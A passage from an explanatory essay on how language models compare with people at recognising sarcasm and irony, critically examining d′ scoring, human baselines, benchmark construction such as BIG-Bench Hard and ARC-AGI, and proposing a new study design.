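| Surface cues | 3 | Quotation marks round "superb", the word "however" before the bad news, or a line break before the remark |
| Something to echo | 1 | Before the show, Cathy confidently predicts a superb performance |
| Shared knowledge stated | 1 | The story adds that both singers know they did poorly |
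| A listener who wasn't there | 2 | Amy says it to Bob, who waited in a bar; one version adds that Bob knows nothing about the show |
| A lie | 2 | Amy says it to a strict director who may dismiss singers; one version adds that she doesn't want to be blamed |

The researchers translated the stories from English into Chinese and had 300 Chinese-speaking adults judge 14 each on seven-point scales. They gave all 140 stories to ten models, counting DeepSeek-V3.1 twice because they ran it with and without step-by-step reasoning. The others included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-4, all released in 2025. Each person and model rated how ironic the remark was and answered four questions: whether the speaker believes things went well, whether the speaker wants the listener to believe it, whether the listener will, and whether the speaker expects the listener to. These questions are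 close to the conditions Grice's account sets for an openly false statement.

The models answered all four supporting questions better than people did. They were right about the speaker's belief 96.7% of the time, against 90.0% for people, and about the speaker's intention 83.6% of the time, against 73.2%. People did better on irony itself, with 74.6% against 68.9% for the models.

For the irony question, Guo and colleagues count 80 of the 140 stories as ironic and 60 as not. People had a hit rate of 0.87 and a false alarm rate of 0.38, for a d′ of 1.42 and a c of −0.41. Every model had a hit rate of about 0.99 and a false alarm rate between 0.67 and 0.78. The models had a higher d′ than people, from 1.62 to 2.07, and a c from −1.34 to −1.64. The researchers conclude that the models are at least as sensitive to irony as people but report it far too often.

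The d′ figures are less reliable than they look. When a judge catches every ironic story, the hit rate is 1 and z(1) is infinite, so researchers usually count half a miss instead of none. The results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some others are consistent with that correction. With it, catching all 80 stories instead of 79 raises d′ by about 0.25, most of the difference between the two highest-scoring models. The paper's table of supporting questions also wrongly gives Gemini 2.0 Flash a d′ of −0.05, which would be worse than guessing, on a question where the model raised no false alarms and caught almost half of the positive cases.

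Another difficulty is that the 60 stories without irony are of two kinds. The counts fit 20 stories in which things went well or fairly well and the speaker means what she says, and 40 in which she is lying or talking to somebody who doesn't know what happened. A judge who called a remark ironic whenever it conflicted with events would catch all 80 ironic stories, pass the 20 sincere ones and wrongly flag the other 40. With the correction for a perfect hit rate, this judge would have a d′ of 2.07 and a c of −1.46. Gemini 2.5 Pro had exactly these scores, and its d′ was the highest in the study. The match doesn't prove that Gemini applied such a rule, but it does mean that a judge who never considers what the listener knows can beat people on d′ with these stories.

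Moving the cut-off could have improved the Arabic system in the 2022 study, but no cut-off will separate lies from irony if a model scores them as equally ironic.

The ratings suggest that this is roughly what happened. In the version where Amy doesn't want to be blamed, the models recognised the lie. Their average rating for whether she wants the listener to think well of the show rose from 0.14 to 0.91, while people's rose from 0.25 to 0.75. People also sharply lowered their irony ratings for this version, but the models lowered theirs much less. Guo and colleagues call this intent-irony decoupling, because the models recognise the speaker's intention but make little use of it when they judge irony. Stories with an uninformed listener gave a similar result.

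An instruction in the prompt may have contributed to the decoupling. The models were instructed that when a speaker's words differ from the speaker's real attitude, their probability of irony should be consistent with their answers about belief and intent. A liar's words also differ from the liar's real attitude, so a model could take this as a reason to rate lies as ironic. People were instructed to read the stories carefully and answer the questions. Running the models without that line would show how much of the decoupling comes from the wording.

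The ratings across the five versions of the story are consistent with the models using a simple conflict rule. People's average irony rating rose steadily from 0.09 when the show went well to 0.85 when it was a disaster. The models' ratings rose from 0.38 in the second mildest version, where the audience gave polite applause, to between 0.93 and 0.95 in the three worst. People were less sure than the models about the middle version, where Amy sings well but Cathy goes off key in one solo, so "superb" might be a kind exaggeration or a dig at Cathy.

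The researchers also argue that the models don't use the mechanisms that the echoic and pretence theories describe, because adding an earlier prediction for the remark to echo, or weakening the shared knowledge, changed people's ratings of irony more than the models'. The evidence about the echo is weak because a model that already rates the remark at 0.93 can hardly rate it higher. The evidence about shared knowledge is better because those ratings should have fallen and had plenty of room to fall.

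Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to DeepSeek's results. The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded models for finding irony, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that ten stories are a narrow base and that the results may not carry over from translated Chinese to other languages. The stories cover irony in general and rely on a plain contrast between words and events, so they leave out deadpan remarks and other kinds that are hard to spot. The correct answers come from the researchers' theory of irony, and people disagreed with it in 38% of the stories it counts as not ironic. For example, Amy could plausibly be joking with Bob in the bar.

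### Short stories with a clear answer

On stories that contain no lies, the strongest models have matched people since at least 2023. That year, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues tested three models for *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). They included irony in a set of psychological tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Fifty people and the three models read 12 short stories that each ended with an ironic or a sincere remark, and said whether the speaker believed the remark. Each model took the test 15 times. GPT-4 did slightly better than people, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B did clearly worse.

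The two weaker models made different kinds of errors, which a single accuracy figure would not show. GPT-3.5 made no mistakes on sincere remarks but missed some ironic ones, a pattern consistent with a bias toward classifying remarks as sincere. LLaMA2-70B made mistakes on both, so it was poor at telling them apart.

Another test in the set shows how much a model's bias toward one answer can distort a comparison with people. In each story, someone gives offence by accident. For example, Lisa tells Jill that Jill's bedroom curtains are horrible, when Jill has just bought them. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no in every story. LLaMA2-70B beat people, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 runs. GPT-4 did badly because it usually answered that this wasn't clear from the story.

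Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every answer right. For versions they wrote in which the speaker evidently did know, people and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers as it did for a neutral remark, so its perfect score probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know. Similarly, a model that always answers "sarcastic" would get a perfect score on a test with only sarcastic texts.

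Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy, in *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, compared people with GPT-4 and with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They wrote two versions of each of 56 short stories, one in which the final remark was sarcastic and one in which it was literal. Sometimes the two versions differed by a single word, such as "slowly" in place of "quickly". Half of the 448 questions tested whether the person or model had understood the sarcasm, and the other half tested whether they had followed the story.

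| | GPT-4 | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the story | 89.28% | 95.55% | 94.20% |
| Questions about sarcasm | 84.82% | 93.30% | 91.51% |

On sarcasm, o3 beat people by the equivalent of four questions out of 224. GPT-4 trailed people by about 15 questions, but it was also about five points behind on the control questions about the story, so part of its difficulty had nothing to do with sarcasm. Few of the other comparisons have control questions that would show this.

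The human side of the comparison is weak. There were only a few participants, and none was a native speaker of English, though their English was good. Some may not have known the rules of the sports in the stories. On stories about work, people scored only 71.43% and GPT-4 scored 89.29%, a gap that reflects the small sample more than the subject of the stories. Tamás and colleagues write that they cannot claim o3 outperformed humans. The study is good evidence that a strong model of 2025 rarely misreads sarcasm when a story supplies everything the reader needs, but poor evidence on whether that performance is "human-level", the term in its title.

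The o3 result also qualifies the earlier finding that reasoning models do badly on sarcasm. On the Reddit replies of SARC Triples, o3-mini trailed GPT-4o, but on these stories the full-sized o3 beat GPT-4 by more than eight points. The two comparisons use different models and different questions, but one plausible explanation is that a story gives a reasoning model facts to reason from, while a Reddit reply on its own often doesn't.

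### The same judgments on a different mix of texts

Whether people or models score higher can depend on the share of sarcastic texts, even if the judges and their answers stay the same. Abu Farha and colleagues' English test set was 14% sarcastic. The table shows what the majority vote and the system would score at other shares if each kept the same hit rate and false alarm rate.

| Share of sarcastic texts | People, F1 | System, F1 | People, accuracy | System, accuracy |
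|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.74 | 83% | 78% |
| 14% (the real test) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 86% | 88% |
| 2% | 0.19 | 0.23 | 86% | 92% |

On a balanced set, people would lead clearly on both measures. If only 2% of the comments were sarcastic, which is closer to the rate in ordinary online conversation, the system would lead on both. Sensitivity is 1.96 for people and 1.77 for the system in all three rows. The system does better when sarcasm is rare because it flags comments less readily. Real readers would probably also flag less readily after a few hundred sincere comments, so the last row may be unfair to them.

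A company that wants to find sarcastic complaints among thousands of messages should look at precision and recall at its own rate of sarcasm, and can adjust a model's cut-off to suit. To compare how well models and people recognise sarcasm, d′ is the better measure because it doesn't depend on the proportion of sarcastic texts or on the cut-off. But the test must produce enough errors to measure, and its sincere texts must be hard for the right reasons. Guo and colleagues' conflict rule gets a d′ of 2.07 on a set where most of the remarks without irony are lies or are made to people who don't know the facts. If those remarks were all sincere, the same rule would be almost perfect.

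The choice of people matters as much as the choice of measure. In English, the 2022 system beat the average reader and roughly tied with a vote of five readers, and a vote of fifty might have beaten it. Neither comparison is obviously the right one. A customer's message normally has one reader, which favours comparing the system with individuals. But a vote shows how much of the author's meaning readers can recover from the text, so it is a more useful guide to what a better model could achieve.

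The gap between models and people also depends on the kind of text. On self-contained stories where a sarcastic remark contrasts with a literal one, the strongest models of 2023 to 2025 equalled or beat people. People did better, by about six points of accuracy, on stories that mix irony with lies, where the judge must use the speaker's intention as well as detect a conflict. That result comes from ten stories and models that are now more than a year old.

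## When a gap between people and models is worth researching

On some texts people still recognise sarcasm better than models do, and this looks like a reason to work on the problem. If people can do something that models cannot, then it is possible, and somebody can try to find out how. But the argument only works if four things are true:

1. People do the task better than models from the same input, so a better result is possible.
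2. The gap comes from a difference in ability, not from the labels or the scoring.
3. The gap will not close by itself as general models improve.
4. Closing it would teach researchers something, or make something possible, beyond a higher score on one benchmark.

Any of these can fail on its own. Listeners who hear a speaker's voice may beat a model that reads the transcript, but that shows the value of tone rather than a fault in the model. A gap can also be real and still not justify a research project, because next year's models will close it or because nobody needs it closed.

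### Avoidable error

Engineers have long used human performance as a guide to what is possible. Andrew Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide to building such systems, starts from the optimal error rate, the error that remains even for a judge at the ceiling. With the ceiling of 84% in the example about meetings, it is 16%. Any error beyond that is avoidable:

avoidable error = system's error − optimal error

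Ng measures the system's error on its training data to separate this problem from poor performance on new texts. A prompted model has no training data for the task, so researchers have to use its error on a labelled test set instead.

For most tasks nobody knows the optimal error rate, so Ng uses human error in its place. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and a person 2%, the optimal rate is 2% or lower, so at least 8 points of the system's error are avoidable. If the system beats the person, it may still have room to improve, because a judge better than both might exist.

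The answer also depends on which people the model is compared with. In Ng's example, a person with basic training misreads 15% of x-rays, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a team of doctors who discuss each image 2%. Ng uses the team's 2% to estimate the optimal error rate, which cannot be higher than a rate some people achieve. For sarcasm, the choice is usually between the average reader and a majority vote. Here are some invented error rates for one model and five readers on the same texts.

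| Human reference | Human error | Model's error | Model's error minus human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five readers | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| Majority vote of the five | 12% | 15% | +3 points |

For the same model and readers, the sign of the gap depends on the human baseline. An engineer who compared the model with the average reader would think it had already passed people, while one who compared it with the readers' vote would know that at least three points of its error were avoidable. By Ng's reasoning, the vote is the better baseline.

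The choice of human reference matters most when a system is already close to human performance. If the system is wrong 40% of the time, any of the doctors will do as a reference. Ng's lecture *Understanding human level performance* gives an example where the system is close. Taking 0.5% as the human error leaves 0.2 points of avoidable error, while taking 0.7% leaves practically none. Sarcasm detectors are close to people on most of the texts where anyone has compared them.

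Ng gives three reasons why progress is easier on tasks people do well. People can label the data, they can explain how they got an answer the system missed, and their error rate sets a realistic target. None of this helps much with recommending books or predicting the stock market, which people do badly. People rarely misread sarcasm in short stories that supply all the facts, but strangers often miss it in tweets. For tweets, only the writers can supply the labels, and a reader who missed the sarcasm cannot explain how to recognize it.

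A system that beats people overall may still trail them on some part of the data. Ng imagines a speech recogniser that is better than people on noisy recordings but worse on very fast speech, and says human intuition can still help with the fast speech. Abu Farha and colleagues tested people and a system on pairs of texts, where the task was to pick the sarcastic one. In English, people's majority vote was right and the system wrong on 24 of the 200 pairs, and the reverse happened on 4. In Arabic the counts were 12 and 11, so there is much less to learn from people there.

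### Tasks chosen because models trailed people

In 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues made BIG-Bench Hard, a well-known benchmark that includes the Snarks task, by filtering the more than 200 language tasks in BIG-Bench and keeping only tasks that showed a gap between people and models. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the main filtering rules, and *Big-Bench Hard*, a reference article on systems-analysis.ru, gives the number of tasks left after each.

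| Tasks removed | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| None | 209 |
| Those with more than three subtasks | 187 |
| Those with fewer than 103 examples | 130 |
| Those without scores from human raters | 85 |
| Those that a program could not mark by multiple choice or exact match | 78 |
| Those where the best model had beaten the average human rater | 36 |
| Those that the researchers judged unsuitable, for example because they were ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge | 23 |

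The comparison with people removed 42 tasks, more than half of those remaining at that stage. Snarks stayed in, so sarcasm met the requirement in 2022.

For most of the surviving tasks, the gap closed in the same paper that introduced them. Suzgun and colleagues gave the models worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the average score of Codex, an OpenAI model, rose from 56.6% to 73.9%, above the average human rater's 67.7%. With no change to the model, Codex went from beating that rater on 5 of the 23 tasks to 17, so much of the gap came from how researchers had asked the questions. The reasoning did not help on a few tasks, including Snarks.

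These results also illustrate Ng's problem of choosing which people to compare a model with. With reasoning, Codex scored about six points above the average rater and about 20 points below the best rater, who scored 94.4%. The human scores were also unreliable because the tasks changed while raters were working on them, raters saw only samples of the questions, and some could use the internet. Suzgun and colleagues warned against treating a score above the average rater's as proof of human-level reasoning.

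*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* set a different requirement for its replacement tasks, including SARC Triples. The researchers revised each task until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. This rule does not depend on human performance, so a low score on SARC Triples shows that the task is hard for models but is not evidence that people would find it easier.

### How sarcasm fares

The evidence that people do better than models when both get the same input is mixed. People beat the best English system of 2022 on the pairs, and they beat 2025 models on stories that mix irony with lies. But Gole and Miranskyy's best fine-tuned model matched the average of five readers on Reddit comments, and OpenAI's o3 matched people on the stories that Tamás and colleagues wrote.

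Labels and scoring account for some of the apparent gaps. On the 2022 English texts, for example, whether people or models score higher depends on how common sarcasm is in the test set. Question format also matters. Tamás and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 89.3% of open questions correctly but only 84.8% of fixed-choice questions, while people did about equally well on both. Using only fixed-choice questions would therefore have shown a larger gap.

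It is less clear whether the gap will close by itself. Song and colleagues conclude from the studies they surveyed that making models larger does not guarantee that they understand implied meaning, especially when sarcasm depends on culture or context. The poor results of the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on SARC Triples fit that view. But Gole and Miranskyy found that scores after fine-tuning rose steadily with model size within each model family, and o3 closed the gap that GPT-4 had with people on the stories by Tamás and colleagues.

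Closing the gap might also help models understand other kinds of implied meaning. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares people and models on sentences with "if". People who hear "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you ten dollars" normally infer that they won't get the money unless they mow, but people who hear "If you're hungry, there are biscuits in the cupboard" don't infer that there are no biscuits if they aren't hungry. The models mostly understood the literal logic but were poor at inferring what the speaker meant, and they chose the literal reading when the two conflicted.

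That looks like the same weakness as in sarcasm, a failure to use what the speaker is trying to do. But the models read the sentences with "if" too literally, whereas in the stories with lies they called too many remarks ironic. A method that simply made models less literal would help with the "if" sentences but cause more false alarms about sarcasm. To help with both, a method would have to make models better at working out speakers' intentions, and nobody has yet shown that work on sarcasm does this.

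### Gaps that general progress closed

The main reason to doubt that sarcasm is worth researching is how quickly other gaps between people and models have closed. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, reviewed human scores on popular language benchmarks. On MathQA, a set of mathematical questions in ordinary language, people were right 87% of the time and systems 54.2%. They wrote that gaps like this "should encourage further research". Two years later, less time than many doctoral theses take, AI reasoning systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

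The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the most determined attempt to build research on such gaps. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) adopts "easy for humans, hard for AI" as a design guideline. The puzzles need only elementary knowledge, and nobody can memorise the answers because each puzzle is different. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026), a survey, reports that people score nearly 100% on every version. By then, the best AI score on the first version had risen from near zero to 90.5% in six years, while the best scores on the second and third versions were 54.2% and 13%.

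The ARC designers expect these gaps to close. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the remaining gap between AI and people as one that shifts as models improve and so needs new tests. Its puzzles are interactive environments where the player isn't told the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, judged that the remaining accuracy gap on the first two versions of the benchmark was mainly an engineering problem, but that the efficiency gap still needed new ideas.

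Sarcasm researchers can first reply that progress in mathematics and programming had help that sarcasm detection lacks. *ARC Prize 2025* connects the success of reasoning systems to tasks with a feedback signal that a program can verify. A program can check the answer to an equation or run a piece of code millions of times, but it cannot check whether the writer of "Great, another meeting" was annoyed, so developers cannot produce unlimited training examples in the same way. It is plausible, then, that sarcasm detection will improve more slowly than mathematics, although o3's results on the short stories show that it can improve with models built for other purposes.

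A gap can also justify building a test, even if it does not justify building a method. Chain of contradiction helped GPT-4o but not GPT-4.1-mini, so a prompt tuned to one model may not help a later one. A good test can be given to every new model, and the ARC-AGI series is influential mainly as a set of tests. This suggests that sarcasm researchers would get more lasting value from carefully built sets of texts and human answers than from another prompting method.

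### Weak human baselines

Researchers usually measure the model's score much more carefully than the human score it is compared with. Declerck and colleagues examined SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, and the best systems beat people on six of them. On most of the tasks, people had answered only a sample of the questions the systems answered, in one case 3% of them. The human score was a majority vote on some tasks and an average of individual scores on another. Reported pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. On a reading test with true-or-false answers, people were wrong 18% of the time, and their pay was not reported.

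Some of the answers marked correct were also wrong. One passage explains that washing your hair with shower gel works about as well as using shampoo, but the official answer to "Is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel?" is yes. A system that has learned the quirks of the training data may score higher on this question than a careful reader.

Differences between readers add to the uncertainty. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025) collected at least six human answers to each of its 300 questions about implied meaning in Slovene. People were right about 85% of the time on average, but the standard deviation between individuals reached 16 points on one type of question. If readers of sarcasm vary that much, the average score of six readers has a standard error of 16 / √6, or about 6.5 points, which is as large as most of the gaps between people and models in the sarcasm literature.

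The remedy is mostly better reporting, which takes little effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models on chemical and biological risks, calls for developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. Sarcasm studies would not do better against a similar standard. Tamás and colleagues, for instance, say only that their number of participants was limited.

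Most of these faults lower the human score, so weak human baselines do not show that the gap is imaginary. Tired, badly paid or non-native readers make models look better, and some reports that models have matched people may therefore hide a gap. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports neither the claim that systems are superhuman nor the claim that people are still ahead.

### When a new cut-off is enough

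Some gaps arise because people and models differ in how readily they label a text sarcastic, and these need very little research. The 2022 Arabic system is the clearest case, since an engineer could have closed most of its F1 gap in an afternoon by choosing a better cut-off on a few hundred labelled texts.

In Guo, Sun and Guan's study of irony and lies, the models rated many lies as highly ironic, so changing the cut-off for irony would have helped little.

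Tests that change one thing at a time can find such failures when an overall score does not. The models in that study had a higher overall d′ than people, so a researcher who looked only at that number would have seen no gap. Likewise, a single average over Mahato and colleagues' machine-written and human material would have hidden the models' failure on human speech. Failures like these are better research targets than a low average, because they suggest what to fix.

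### A study that could show a real gap

No published study of sarcasm tests current models against a careful human baseline on texts the models have not seen. The parts exist separately, and a single team could combine them.

The texts should be new and written by people. Most sarcasm datasets have been online for years, so developers may have collected them for training, and machine-written sarcasm is too easy to make a good test. The researchers could ask several hundred people for messages they had sent in the past month and keep the collection private. Each sender would supply a label and an explanation for each message, along with the messages that preceded it. Some of those earlier messages would be from other people, so the researchers would need their consent too. Abu Farha and colleagues raise this problem about releasing conversations.

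The sincere texts need as much care as the sarcastic ones. If they were ordinary messages about train times, any judge could tell them apart from sarcasm. Each sender could supply a sincere compliment and a polite fib, such as "I love the jumper" to an aunt who knitted it. The sender knows the fib is false but wants the aunt to believe it. A judge who only looks for a clash between words and facts would call it sarcastic.

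People and models should then see exactly the same material, once with the message alone and once with the conversation and a few facts about the sender added. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of workplace decisions, shows one way to collect the human answers. Seven workers judged each of 1,200 scenarios. They followed the same instructions as the models, apart from the answer format, and the researchers inserted dummy scenarios to catch inattentive workers. For sarcasm, the readers should also be native speakers of the sender's variety of English, and researchers should publish every answer so that others can calculate both individual and majority scores.

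Readers and models would rate each message for sarcasm from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no. The researchers could then compare how much sarcasm each group catches at the same false alarm rate, say 10%, so that the comparison isn't affected by one group being readier to say "sarcastic". The models should include the strongest available, with prompts chosen on separate texts, and a few from earlier years.

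With 1,000 sarcastic and 1,000 other texts, and judges about as good as those of 2022, each d′ would have a standard error of about 0.07. That is just small enough to detect a difference of 0.2, the size of the uncertain English gap in 2022. Seven readers per text would make 14,000 judgments. At 20 seconds each, that is about 78 hours of paid reading, or twice that for both versions, which is cheap by the standards of AI research.

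| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Models match the majority vote in both versions | There is no sign of avoidable error, and sarcasm in text is a poor target for new methods |
| Models beat individuals but trail the vote | The texts contain information that models miss, though most single readers miss it too |
| Models trail people on yes-or-no answers but not at equal false alarm rates | Users need a better cut-off, not a better model |
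| People lead only when they see the conversation | Models use context badly, and research should concentrate on that |
| People lead mainly on the polite fibs | Models confuse lies with sarcasm, which may also matter outside sarcasm |
| Both do badly in both versions | The messages do not contain the sender's meaning, and only more information could help |

Testing the older models would show whether a gap is closing. If people led the 2024 models by ten points, the 2025 models by six and the 2026 models by two, it would make sense to wait. There would be much better reason to start a project if the gap stayed the same size over three years while the same developers' models improved enormously at mathematics.

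Researchers would need a separate experiment to find out whether closing the gap would be useful elsewhere. They could train a model on the new texts until it caught up with people, then test it on the sentences about lawns and biscuits without training it on those. If it improved there as well, it would have learned something about speakers' intentions. If it improved only on sarcasm, the work might still be useful to a company with sarcastic customers, but researchers would have learned little about how models understand people.
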